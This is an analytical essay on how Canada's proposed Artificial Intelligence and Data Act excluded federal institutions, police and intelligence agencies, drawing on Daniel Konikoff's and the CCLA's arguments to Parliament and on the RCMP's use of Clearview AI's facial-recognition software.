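# Daniel Konikoff on the exclusion of government, police and national-security uses from Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

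## Who Daniel Konikoff is and what the bill left out

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law that would have placed duties on companies that design, sell or run certain AI systems. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which Parliament never passed. AIDA would not have applied to government departments and agencies, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. It would also have exempted products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Civil liberties groups objected to both exclusions, and Daniel Konikoff was one of the people who took the objection to Parliament in 2023.

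Konikoff is a sociologist who studies policing and technology. In 2023 he worked for the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), an independent rights organisation, as interim head of its program on privacy, technology and surveillance. He completed his doctorate at the University of Toronto's Centre for Criminology and Sociolegal Studies in 2024. His research has examined how Canada governs police use of facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify or verify a person. The University of Alberta's *Welcome to new hire* (2024) announced his tenure-track post, starting 1 July 2024, and the university's directory lists him as an assistant professor of sociology. In July 2023 Konikoff (2023), writing in the Ottawa newspaper *The Hill Times*, called Bill C-27 "empty legislation in search of substance". He and Tashi Alford-Duguid, a staff lawyer,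 wrote the CCLA's brief on the bill for the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (the industry committee), where Konikoff testified on 2 November 2023.

### Bill C-27 and what AIDA would have required

Bill C-27 would have enacted three statutes. The first, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the existing federal rules on how businesses handle personal information. The second would have set up a tribunal to impose penalties under the CPPA and hear appeals. The third was AIDA. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written for the Library of Parliament, traces the two privacy statutes to an earlier bill that died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. AIDA was new, and the government added it to a package that was already about business.

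AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, which the bill as tabled left cabinet to define later by regulation. Anyone responsible for designing, developing or offering an AI system, or for managing its operation, would first have had to determine whether it was high-impact. If it was, they would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, check that their safeguards worked, and keep records. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss to an individual. "Biased output" meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. Anyone who offered or ran a high-impact system would also have had to publish a plain-language description of it. If its use caused or was likely to cause material harm, the person responsible would have had to tell the minister as soon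 as feasible.

The minister could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense, and order it to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that breached its duties faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

A separate part of AIDA created three criminal offences, with prison terms of up to five years less a day for individuals:

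- possessing or using personal information for an AI system while knowing or believing that it came from an offence;
- making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that, where the harm then occurred;
- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, where the loss then occurred.

None of this took effect. The bill passed second reading on 24 April 2023, in two votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112 (Parliament of Canada, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, 2022). The industry committee then held 34 meetings on it between September 2023 and September 2024 but never sent it back to the House. The bill lapsed when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, ending the session.

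### The four limits on its reach

Three of the four limits were in section 3, under the heading "Non-application". *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the wording, which the minister's amendments of November 2023 did not change.

Subsection 3(1) of AIDA excluded any "government institution as defined in section 3 of the Privacy Act", the federal law on how federal bodies handle personal information. According to *Re: Bill C-27* (2024), a critique of the exclusion, that definition covers every department, ministry of state, body or office in the Privacy Act's schedule, plus parent Crown corporations and their wholly owned subsidiaries. The schedule includes the RCMP, the border agency, the defence department and the intelligence agencies. The exclusion applied regardless of what a system did, so AIDA would not have covered a government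 chatbot answering tax questions or a police tool for matching faces.

Subsection 3(2) looked at the thing and not the institution. It excluded any "product, service or activity" under the "direction or control" of three office-holders:

- the Minister of National Defence, under paragraph (a);
- the Director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), under paragraph (b);
- the Chief of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the signals intelligence agency, under paragraph (c).

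Subsection 3(1) already excluded the defence department, CSIS and CSE, so these paragraphs would have an effect only if they also covered the companies that supply them. Tim McSorley read them that way. He is national coordinator of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition that works on the effects of national-security and anti-terrorism laws. He told the industry committee that companies could build tools for these agencies without assessing them for harm or bias or doing anything to reduce either. He also asked what would happen if such a tool was leaked, stolen or sold abroad.

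The scope of McSorley's reading depends on the phrase "direction or control", which AIDA does not define. A program that a contractor writes to CSE's specification, and that only CSE runs, easily fits the phrase. A commercial product sold to banks, retailers and CSIS fits less well, because CSIS controls its own copy and how it uses it but has little control over the product itself. If the phrase were read narrowly, the vendor would still have had duties under AIDA for the version it sold to everyone. McSorley's warning therefore seems right for custom-built tools but uncertain for off-the-shelf ones.

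Paragraph 3(2)(d) would have let cabinet add to the list, by regulation, "any other person who is responsible for a federal or provincial department or agency". The three offices listed before it were all in defence and intelligence, but the paragraph did not limit additions to those fields. Cabinet could have named the Commissioner of the RCMP, the president of the border agency or the head of a provincial ministry, and so exempted products under that person's control from the Act without a vote in Parliament. Perhaps no government would have used the power so freely, and the bill lapsed before the question came up.

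The last limit lay outside section 3. AIDA's Part 1, which contained all the duties on high-impact systems, was titled "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Private Sector". It covered people who processed data for an AI system, or who designed, developed, offered or managed one, only if they did so "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce". A city or provincial police force that searches a face database for a suspect is not engaged in trade or commerce, so Part 1 did not cover it, even though section 3 named neither kind of force. The limit was general rather than aimed at policing. In an example from the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2022), a university researcher who publishes a model has no obligations under AIDA, partly because publishing it is not a commercial activity.

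### Whom each limit caught

The criminal offences were in Part 2, which had no trade-and-commerce condition, but section 3 applied to the whole Act. Together, the two rules give some odd results.

| Who | Duties on high-impact systems | Criminal offences | Provision that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCMP and other federal institutions | No | No | 3(1) |
| Municipal and provincial police | No, in ordinary police work | Yes, on the wording | Trade-and-commerce limit |
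| Company supplying a tool under the control of the defence minister, CSIS or CSE | No, for that tool | No, for that tool | 3(2)(a) to (c) |
| Company selling to police across a provincial or national border | Yes | Yes | None, unless cabinet used 3(2)(d) |
| Company selling only inside one province | Probably not | Yes | Trade-and-commerce limit |

On this reading, a municipal police force that ran an AI system on personal information it knew was stolen could have committed an offence under AIDA, while the RCMP, as an institution, could not have. The difference has no obvious reason and may be an accident of drafting.

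On the more natural reading, AIDA excluded the RCMP but not the companies that sold to it. Under subsection 3(1), the Act did not apply "with respect to" a government institution, which could be read to cover sales to one. But if that subsection already excluded everything a vendor did for a federal body, paragraphs 3(2)(a) to (c) would have added almost nothing. So a foreign firm that licensed face-matching software to the RCMP would have had to assess the software and reduce its risk of bias, if the regulations classed it as high-impact.

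The excluded institutions would have had none of the duties that AIDA placed on operators of high-impact systems. The Government of Canada illustrated AIDA with two imaginary businesses. Firm A trains a high-impact system and puts it on the market, so it must test the system, build in safeguards and give buyers documentation. Firm B puts the system into operation, so it must make sure that its use is appropriate given the limits Firm A has documented, monitor the system, and publish a description of it. If the RCMP took Firm B's place, Firm B's duties would not apply. Firm A would still have to write its documentation, but nothing in AIDA would oblige the police to act on it. With facial recognition, a good deal depends on decisions that a vendor has little say over: which photograph an officer submits, how close a match has to be, and what the officer does next.

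### Why the government wrote a private-sector law

The government's public case for AIDA was about markets. Its companion document described a technology spreading through the economy without clear standards, which made it hard for consumers to trust it and for businesses to show that they used it responsibly. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Bill C-27 summary* similarly listed monitoring "company compliance" among the new AI and Data Commissioner's tasks. The bill's preamble tied economic growth to trust in the digital marketplace.

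The Government of Canada also named three gaps in existing law. People may never learn that an AI system has discriminated against them, so they cannot complain to a human rights commission. Many sensitive uses of AI fall under no existing sector regulator. And protection varies from one setting to another because there are no minimum standards. The first and third gaps apply to the public sector as much as to business. A person wrongly flagged by a police system is no more likely to find out than a job applicant rejected by a screening program. In the same document, the government counted biased facial recognition among the incidents that had eroded public trust, and it listed systems that identify people remotely from biometric data as likely high-impact systems. The document contains no explanation of why public bodies that use the same technology should fall outside the Act.

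Constitutional law explains part of AIDA's design. Canada's constitution divides law-making between Parliament and the provinces. Parliament has power over trade and commerce, which the courts have read as covering mainly trade that crosses provincial or national borders. The provinces have power over property and civil rights, municipal institutions and the administration of justice, which includes most local policing. The first aim in AIDA's purpose clause was "to regulate international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems". The companion document uses the same phrase without setting out the constitutional argument, but the wording leaves little doubt that the drafters were relying on the trade power. A federal statute regulating how the Toronto police run their software would have invited a challenge from Ontario. The offences in Part 2 did not need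 the trade condition because Parliament has a separate power over criminal law.

That explains why AIDA left out municipal and provincial forces, but not why it included subsection 3(1). Parliament does not need the trade power to regulate federal departments or the RCMP, and it already regulates them through the Privacy Act. It could have added a part to AIDA for federal institutions on a different constitutional basis, so leaving them out was a policy choice.

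One possible reason for the exclusion is that the government already had rules for its own use of AI. Ashley Casovan, an AI governance specialist, told the industry committee that this use is covered by a federal directive on automated decision-making. But her evidence, reproduced on openparliament.ca, gives little support to a clean split between public and private. She said most departments buy their AI systems rather than build them, so the government's procurement rules should match AIDA. Konikoff similarly told the committee that security agencies often carry out their public mandates with AI they have acquired privately.

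AIDA's enforcement scheme suggests a more practical reason for the exclusion, though the companion document does not mention it. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry was to run the scheme with help from a commissioner the minister would appoint from among senior officials. If AIDA had applied to the RCMP, one minister could have ordered an agency in another minister's portfolio to hand over its records or switch off a system. Fines set as a share of global revenue also make no sense for a police force. To cover federal institutions, the drafters would have had to delete subsection 3(1), set different penalties and choose a different enforcer, presumably one outside cabinet.

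## The case Konikoff and the CCLA put to Parliament

In September 2023 the CCLA asked Parliament to bring the excluded bodies under AIDA. Its *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* (Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv, 2023) made 23 recommendations on the whole bill. Thirteen were about AIDA, and three of those were about who fell outside it. The CCLA offered all thirteen as a fallback in case Parliament did not scrap AIDA entirely.

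### The argument for covering both sectors

The argument fills about a page under the heading "Limited Application". Konikoff and colleagues first argued that national-security and police bodies had a history of problematic AI use and that AIDA would let them keep "evading governance". Their two examples were a woman who lost her refugee status in a case involving facial recognition and the RCMP's use of tools that gather data from suspects' devices.

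Konikoff and the CCLA also argued that it is hard to separate the government's part in an AI system from the company's, because public bodies often acquire their AI from companies and public contracts help pay for what companies develop. They saw government-funded work and mixed ventures as falling between purely public and purely private action, with no clear standard for telling these categories apart. They wrote that the committee should presume organisations would exploit this uncertainty for their own ends and against human rights. On this view, a statute for companies alone misses the harms that companies and agencies produce together, and there is "little use" in legislating for the two sectors independently.

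The examples do not cover all the bodies whose exclusion the submission criticizes. The refugee decision came from the immigration department and the device tools belonged to the RCMP, both federal institutions excluded under subsection 3(1). Konikoff and colleagues described no incident at the defence department, CSIS or CSE, whose suppliers subsection 3(2) protected. Intelligence agencies work in secret, so an outside group could hardly have compiled a list of incidents. That secrecy may itself be a good reason to regulate their tools, but Konikoff and colleagues did not argue this in the submission. They treated all the excluded bodies as one group and used the RCMP and the immigration department as examples of the whole.

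### Recommendations 20 to 22

The three amendments were:

- Recommendation 20: remove subsection 3(2), on products and services under the control of the defence minister, CSIS or CSE;
- Recommendation 21: widen the purpose clause in section 4 beyond trade and commerce to the use of AI in the public sector, with a mention of national-security and public-safety bodies;
- Recommendation 22: change the language throughout the bill, including the title of Part 1, to account for public-sector and national-security bodies.

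None of these recommendations mentions subsection 3(1), the clause that exempted federal institutions. If Parliament had adopted only Recommendations 20 and 21, companies would have had to assess and document high-impact tools they built for defence and intelligence, but the RCMP and CSIS, as federal institutions, would have stayed outside the Act. A new purpose clause would not have changed their exemption. Courts use purpose clauses to interpret doubtful wording, and there is little doubt that subsection 3(1) excludes government institutions.

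Recommendation 22 could fill the gap if read generously. "Language throughout the bill" includes subsection 3(1), and Konikoff and colleagues very probably meant to cover it, since just before the recommendations they urged Parliament to rework AIDA's "non-application provisions", in the plural. But the recommendation gives a drafter little guidance. Its only example is a title, and changing a title would not impose any new duty. The trade-and-commerce condition also appeared in section 5, in the definition of the activities that Part 1 regulated, and Recommendation 21 would have changed only section 4. The failure to mention subsection 3(1) looks like an oversight, because the submission is exact down to the paragraph elsewhere. Recommendation 7, for instance, was to remove paragraph 18(2)(d) of the CPPA.

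Parliamentary procedure may offer another explanation. In its *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023), dated ten days after the CCLA's submission, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group warned that some necessary amendments, such as applying the Act to government institutions, would count as beyond a committee's powers. A House committee may not amend a bill beyond the scope that the House approved at second reading, and the House had approved an AI law for the private sector. Deleting subsection 3(2) was a safer request because it would have left a private-sector law with fewer exceptions. However, Konikoff and colleagues did not mention the rule, and their Recommendations 21 and 22 would have conflicted with it.

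In Recommendation 17, Konikoff and the CCLA proposed creating an independent regulator for AIDA, or sharing oversight of ministerial orders with the Privacy Commissioner, the independent officer of Parliament who oversees federal privacy law. This would have eased the problem of one minister giving orders to another minister's agency, although they proposed it because the minister who wrote the rules would also enforce them. They also wrote that government institutions and law enforcement must come into a "shared or cognate regulatory framework". Cognate means related, so a second statute for the public sector could have satisfied them. This is a better position than their remark that separate legislation has little use, but the two are hard to reconcile.

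### The petition and the hearing

The CCLA had already launched a public petition in July 2023, "AI Regulation Needs to Put Human Rights First", which objected that AIDA left out police and national-security agencies even though they used tools capable of mass surveillance. The petition had over 6,500 signatures according to the submission, over 7,000 according to the CCLA's announcement of the submission, and over 8,000 according to Konikoff's testimony to the committee in November.

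None of the petition's eight demands was to apply AIDA to the police. The closest were that businesses and public bodies be required to tell people when and how they use AI, and that there be more transparency and oversight for AI in national security and procurement. The petition also called for a moratorium on facial recognition, but only in "Canadian industries". The signatures show that several thousand people disliked the bill, but not how many of them cared about the exclusion of the police.

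Konikoff had five minutes for his opening statement on 2 November. Openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology* (2023) records that he used them to propose three amendments that he said Parliament must adopt. The first would recognise privacy as a human right in both the CPPA and AIDA, and protect equality rights against biased algorithms. The second would define sensitive information to include biometric data, such as face images. The third would cut back the exceptions that let companies use personal information without consent. Near the end, he mentioned the exclusion in one sentence, in a list of problems he had not had time to discuss. He called it "dangerous" and offered to say more if members asked.

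Members did not ask Konikoff about the exclusion. According to the official transcript from the House of Commons (2023), they questioned him about consent, privacy impact assessments, automated decisions and the proposed tribunal. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, a Bloc Québécois MP, came closest. He asked what was preventing Parliament from making both the public and private sectors subject to the bill, and whether it had to go further to protect people's data. Konikoff replied that the bill did not go far enough and that the CCLA had set out ways to strengthen it, but he did not mention section 3 or the police. Earlier he had told another member that AIDA's biggest weakness was its lack of a fundamental right to privacy. When a Conservative MP asked for a mark out of ten, he began just below five and settled on two.

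The exclusion was therefore a minor part of Konikoff's oral evidence. He had only five minutes to discuss a bill containing three statutes, and he referred members to the written submission. Still, an MP who relied on the hearing alone would have learned from him that the exclusion was dangerous, but very little about why.

He also signed the Right2YourFace Coalition's *Joint letter on Bill C-27’s impact on oversight of facial recognition technology*, which went to two ministers and the committee's chair with the names of nine organisations and thirty individuals. The letter combines the two exclusions more clearly than the CCLA's recommendations do. The signatories wrote that AIDA did not apply to government institutions that use AI for surveillance, and that it also exempted private technology developed for national-security agencies. They called the result an "unprecedented power imbalance".

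The Right2YourFace Coalition also objected to cabinet's power to add to the exempt list, which Konikoff does not discuss in his submission. Under paragraph 3(2)(d), a department that wanted to use facial recognition might have obtained an exemption for its suppliers after the Act had passed, with no public consultation. This objection is strong because it does not depend on any agency's past conduct and would hold even for someone who accepted the three named exemptions. The letter's signatories were less careful about subsection 3(2) as a whole, which they took to exempt any private technology "developed to be used by" the listed bodies. The bill used a narrower test of direction or control.

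### McSorley, Andrey and the double standard

Five of the seven witnesses that afternoon criticised how AIDA treated government or national security. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group spent the most time on this. He told the committee that security agencies had been open about their interest in AI for facial recognition, surveillance, border security and data analysis, yet no clear framework governed how they developed or used it. If AIDA went ahead, he said, subsection 3(2) should "simply be removed".

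McSorley's amendment is the same as Recommendation 20, but he gave a narrower and simpler reason for it. He said that all AI systems the private sector develops should face regulation, whoever uses them. In making this argument, he accepted AIDA as a law about companies and objected to exempting some of them. Even with the amendment, CSIS itself would have had no new duties.

He linked the exemption to another part of the bill. Under section 47 of the CPPA, a company could have given personal information to a government agency without consent if the agency suspected that the information related to national security, defence or international affairs. Section 48 would have let a company do so on its own initiative if the company itself had that suspicion. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group wanted both sections deleted or, failing that, amended to require reasonable grounds to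 believe that the information related to an imminent threat. Combined with AIDA's exemption, the sections would have let companies give data to an agency on weak grounds, for analysis by software that AIDA did not cover. The disclosure power already existed in privacy law, however. When the committee's chair asked how section 47 differed from that law, McSorley said that it was the same and that he opposed it there as well.

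Sam Andrey, managing director of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, responded to a list of high-impact systems that the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had sent the committee a month earlier. Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications*, reported that the list covered tools for police forces. Andrey saw a "double standard" because a company that developed facial recognition for the police would have to follow AIDA, while the public servants who operated it would not.

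*Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), from The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, gives examples of federal bodies already using the kinds of system on the minister's list. The RCMP and the border agency used biometric technology, and the defence department used AI in hiring. The hiring example is useful because it doesn't involve secrecy or public safety. A national bank that screened applicants with the same software would probably have had to monitor it for bias under AIDA, and it is hard to see why applicants to the defence department should get less protection.

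Andrey, however, wanted Parliament to develop rules for public-sector AI after proper consultation, rather than asking the committee to put officials under AIDA. He said that the amendment would not be easy, and that a commissioner inside the innovation department was badly placed to oversee the whole public sector. A document from The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy similarly accepted AIDA's private-sector scope and called for legislation covering government and political parties. Konikoff had taken part in the October 2023 roundtable behind it, although participation did not imply endorsement. The proposed legislation is close to the "cognate" framework in his own submission, and it avoids the problem of what a committee may amend.

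### What the minister's amendments reached

Champagne sent the committee the full text of his amendments on 28 November 2023, less than four weeks after the hearing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) proposed to define a high-impact system by its intended use, with seven classes of use listed in a schedule. Class 7 was AI that assists a peace officer in law enforcement. "Peace officer" is a Criminal Code term that includes customs officers and some prison staff as well as police. Class 3 covered the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent, so police facial recognition would have counted as high-impact under both classes.

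This was a real concession, at least on vendors. Before selling such a system for the first time, a company would have had to:

- assess the harm that its intended and reasonably foreseeable uses could cause;
- set up measures against harm and biased output, and test whether they worked;
- build in features for human oversight;
- make sure that the system performed reliably, even in unusual conditions;
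- write a manual and give it to whoever ran the system.

The government also confirmed that AIDA would apply when a company supplied a high-impact system to police, courts or health authorities through international or interprovincial trade. This supports reading subsection 3(1) as exempting the RCMP but not its suppliers.

The amendments also placed duties on whoever managed a system's operations. An operator would have had to ensure that people oversaw the system, publish a description of how it was being used, and collect feedback from users. If it had reason to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, it would have had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, it would have had to report to the AI and Data Commissioner and shut the system down until it had fixed the problem. A vendor that ran the software for a police force might have had these duties, but a force that ran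 the software on its own computers would not. So if a bad match led to a wrongful arrest, AIDA would not have required that force to stop using the system or tell anyone.

No amendment changed section 3, so all its exemptions and cabinet's power to add to them remained. A new section 5.1 preserved the trade-and-commerce condition, which excluded local police and probably any software a force wrote for its own use. Cabinet could also have used regulations to delete classes from the schedule, including the one for police, after considering factors such as the severity of the harm and whether another law already dealt with it. The amendments lapsed with the bill.

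Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada answered the calls to regulate government use of AI. It wrote that public institutions work in a different legal setting from companies, because the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms places stricter obligations on them and the Treasury Board already directs how federal bodies use AI. The department is right about the Charter. A person can use it to challenge an unreasonable police search, and a court can exclude the evidence or award damages. But these remedies come after the search and depend on the person finding out that the police used AI.

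The department's case for regulating companies further weakens the reply. Human rights law already forbids employers from discriminating, yet the department wanted AIDA to cover hiring software as well. It explained that without "proactive risk management and transparency measures", AI could have "pervasive but hidden effects" on marginalised groups. If a ban on discrimination is not enough to expose hidden bias in a company's software, it is hard to see why the Charter would be enough to expose it in software the police use.

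### Separate statutes and the European example

Konikoff and his CCLA colleagues conceded that the government had a precedent in Canada's separate privacy laws for the public and private sectors, but argued that AI blurs the line between the two. That argument has limited force, because two statutes can cover a shared project if one binds the company and the other binds the agency. The precedent also gives the government little support, since Canada has privacy laws for both sectors, while Bill C-27 would have created an AI law only for the private sector.

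Both the CCLA and Andrey held up the European Union as a better model. Its AI Act was still under negotiation at the time of the hearing, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The comparison holds for policing, because the Act places duties on public authorities that use AI, including police forces, as well as on the companies that supply it. AIDA would have placed no such duties on the RCMP. The EU law also classes many police uses as high-risk and bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack.

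On national security, the EU example weakens the case for Recommendation 20. The EU Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by state agencies or private contractors. An intelligence service and its supplier can therefore fall outside the European law, much as they would have fallen outside AIDA.

The European exemption depends on the purpose of the use, whereas AIDA's depended on who controlled the product, and cabinet could have added to the list of exempt bodies. A face-matching tool that an intelligence service passes to the police for ordinary investigations therefore comes under the EU's Act. The EU's treaties also leave national security to its member states, which limits what an EU law can do. Canada's Parliament has no such limit, since it is responsible for defence and the federal intelligence agencies. The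 European exemption shows that the CCLA was asking for more than the EU had been willing to enact, but Canada has little reason to copy it.

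## The RCMP, Clearview AI and other cases behind the criticism

The CCLA's passage on AIDA's exclusions does not name Clearview AI, an American company whose face-search software the RCMP used in 2019 and 2020. The case is still the best test of the argument, because an excluded institution was using a private company's tool and privacy commissioners investigated both. Konikoff had also studied the case, and his 2023 conference slides, *Automating the Thin Blue Line*, open with the January 2020 newspaper article that exposed Clearview, then turn to the Toronto police, who first denied using the software and later admitted it. He had interviewed 53 people for the project, including ten from police departments and nine from companies that make police technology. One slide lists governance mechanisms that "don't cut the mustard", including AIDA, the ethics committee's study of facial recognition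 and the Privacy Commissioner's guidance to police, so Konikoff evidently saw the bill as one weak instrument among several.

### How Clearview worked and how its use came out

One federal and three provincial privacy commissioners jointly investigated Clearview AI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) explains how the software worked. An automated crawler searched public web pages, including social media, for pictures containing faces. It copied each picture, along with its title, description and link, into a database that held more than three billion images. A neural network then turned each face into a vector of 512 data points representing its features. When a police officer uploaded a photograph, the software turned the face in it into a vector, compared that with the stored vectors, and displayed the matching pictures.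 Clearview told the commissioners that it held no names or addresses, but each result linked to the page the picture came from, where an officer could look for them.

After the first news stories about Clearview AI, Charlie Angus, a New Democratic MP, asked the Privacy Commissioner to find out whether the RCMP was a customer. The Commissioner's office asked the RCMP on 29 January 2020, and the force said it had not used Clearview. This was wrong, since it had bought two licences the previous October. In February, after news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP, the force admitted using the software.

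Canadian police forces and other organisations had opened 48 accounts with Clearview and run thousands of searches, mostly on free trials, and only the RCMP had paid. Clearview suspended its other Canadian users in March 2020 and withdrew from Canada in July.

Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) gives the details for the RCMP. Its members had at least 19 accounts, in five divisions. Two were paid licences for the force's child exploitation centre and 17 were free trials. The RCMP said that it used Clearview mainly to identify and rescue children who were victims of sexual abuse online. In May 2020 it reported 78 uses in all:

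- 19 to identify victims;
- 14 to find a known suspect who was evading the police;
- 45 to test the software on officers' own faces, other consenting people or objects.

Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP explained that one use could involve several searches, such as with pictures of the same child at different ages. The Commissioner thought this conceivable but did not accept that it accounted for the searches, and concluded that the RCMP had left about 85% of them unexplained. That figure seems to count each reported use as a single search, so it may be too high. However, the RCMP's explanation fits some accounts much better than others. The accounts labelled for victim identification had run 33 searches, fewer than two for each use of that kind. The rest had run 488, about eight for each of the 59 other uses, most of which were supposed to be tests. Unless the labels are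 misleading, the searches that the RCMP explained least well had little to do with rescuing children.

### The findings and the dispute over section 4

The four commissioners published their findings against Clearview in February 2021. The company had argued that it needed no consent because the pictures were public, and that a Clearview search was no more harmful than Googling a person's name. The commissioners rejected both arguments and found that privacy law's exception for "publicly available" information did not cover pictures taken from social media for an unrelated purpose. They also found that consent would not have made the business lawful, because its purpose was inappropriate. In their view, it put everyone under continual surveillance, though the vast majority would never be implicated in a crime. They recommended that Clearview stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting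 the faces of people in Canada, and delete those it had.

In June 2021 Daniel Therrien, then the Privacy Commissioner, found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act as well. Section 4 of the Act lets a government institution collect personal information only if it "relates directly to an operating program or activity of the institution". Therrien reasoned that a police program includes only what the police may lawfully do, so it could not include collecting information from a company that had collected it unlawfully. He argued that allowing this would let institutions pursue their mandates while rewarding companies for breaking the law. He concluded that the RCMP had to find out whether its supplier's practices were lawful.

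The RCMP rejected the finding. It said that section 4 does not expressly require an institution to confirm that a private company has legal authority to collect information. It argued that such a duty would be unreasonable because the force had no expertise in private-sector privacy law. It had relied on Clearview's statement that the images were publicly available. The RCMP accepted that "apparent unlawfulness" could affect its power to collect information, but said there was none in this case.

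The RCMP has a reasonable case on the wording of section 4 alone, which covers the institution's own programs and doesn't mention how a supplier obtained its data. Therrien therefore had to draw the duty from the general principle that public bodies act within the law. He asked Parliament to write the duty into the Privacy Act and, according to openparliament.ca, told the ethics committee that the Act had to change if the principle was unclear. But the RCMP's concession about apparent unlawfulness weakens its position, because a buyer can hardly notice that something appears unlawful without checking, and the RCMP took no active steps to check. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (2021) drew attention to the RCMP's position on the day the findings came out, two years before the association's submission on AIDA.

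The RCMP had also neglected rules that nobody disputed. A Treasury Board directive requires federal institutions to complete a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the risks, before they substantially change how they handle personal information. In January 2020 the force promised to do one before it deployed facial recognition. By June, eight months after its first searches, it had completed only the checklist used to decide whether it needed an assessment. This weakens the government's later argument that the Treasury Board's directions were a reason to leave federal bodies out of AIDA. It also shows that existing rules applied to the RCMP, but nobody enforced them until a newspaper and a data thief had exposed Clearview.

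The Commissioner could only make recommendations, because the Privacy Act gives the office no power to issue orders in such a case. The RCMP still denied that it had broken the Act, but it agreed to train its staff and to set up, within a year, a system for tracking and assessing new ways of collecting personal information. In its *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021), the RCMP welcomed the recommendations as guidance on new technology. It had already started a National Technology Onboarding Program to check new investigative tools against the Privacy Act and the Charter.

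### Clearview in the courts

The provincial commissioners had stronger powers than the federal Commissioner. In December 2021 the commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec each ordered Clearview to do roughly what the joint investigation had recommended, and the company challenged all three orders. The federal Commissioner would have had to apply to the Federal Court for such an order, as the investigators had reminded Clearview in a letter that the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia reproduced in its order.

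The Supreme Court of British Columbia dismissed Clearview's challenge in December 2024, and the province's Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed its appeal on 18 February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). The appeal judges held that the province's privacy law applies to a foreign company that collects images of the faces of people in British Columbia, even after it stops selling there. They also found it reasonable to conclude that the images were not "publicly available" in the legal sense and that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting them. Clearview had said that it could not exclude British Columbians from its database. But during litigation in Illinois it had agreed to take similar steps for that state's residents, and it did not tell the commissioner why it could not do the same for British Columbians.

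Clearview then asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows an application filed in April, a final reply on 1 June and no ruling as of 4 June.

In May 2025, Justice Colin Feasby upheld the Alberta commissioner's order against Clearview but struck out part of the regulation that defines "publicly available", according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King’s Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025), a law firm's account. He held that the narrow definition breached freedom of expression because it would also affect ordinary search engines. Without those words, the exception to the consent requirement extended to social media, so Clearview no longer needed consent under that rule. It still lost because Alberta law separately requires a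 reasonable purpose, and mass surveillance by a private company was not one. Scassa, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, called the result a partial victory for the commissioner. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) lists an appeal scheduled for 9 October 2026. In Quebec, Clearview challenged the order of the Commission d’accès à l’information du Québec (2021) in the Court of Quebec.

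These cases are all about Clearview. None decides whether the RCMP broke section 4, but they are relevant to the RCMP's defence. A judge found in 2025 that the rule on public information was partly unconstitutional, so a police buyer in 2019 could not have been expected to predict exactly how courts would rule. That is a good reason not to demand certainty from the police, but it doesn't excuse a force that asked nobody, when a privacy lawyer could have told it that a private database of billions of scraped faces was at least legally risky.

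### One search under AIDA

Suppose AIDA had been in force as tabled, its regulations had classed face-matching as high-impact, and an RCMP officer had uploaded a suspect's photograph to Clearview.

Clearview would have had all the duties on high-impact systems, since it was an American company offering software to Canadian customers. Its free trials would probably have counted as commerce too. The four commissioners treated them that way under privacy law because the trials existed to sell accounts. Clearview's duties would have included reducing the risk of biased matches and publishing a description of its software. A false match that led to an arrest might have been a harm it had to report to the minister.

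None of these duties addressed the commissioners' main complaint. AIDA's definition of harm left out loss of privacy, so collecting a person's picture without consent would not have been a harm in itself. Clearview could have tested its software thoroughly, published an accurate description of it, and kept scraping photos. Privacy law would still have had to deal with the database. AIDA's offence of using unlawfully obtained personal information would have been hard to apply, because the user had to know or believe that the information was obtained through an offence. Collecting information without consent breached federal privacy law but was not generally an offence, and Clearview insisted that it had done nothing wrong.

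The RCMP would have had no duties under AIDA, because the Act did not apply to government institutions. The officer's search would have been subject to the Privacy Act, the Charter and the force's own policies, as it was in 2019.

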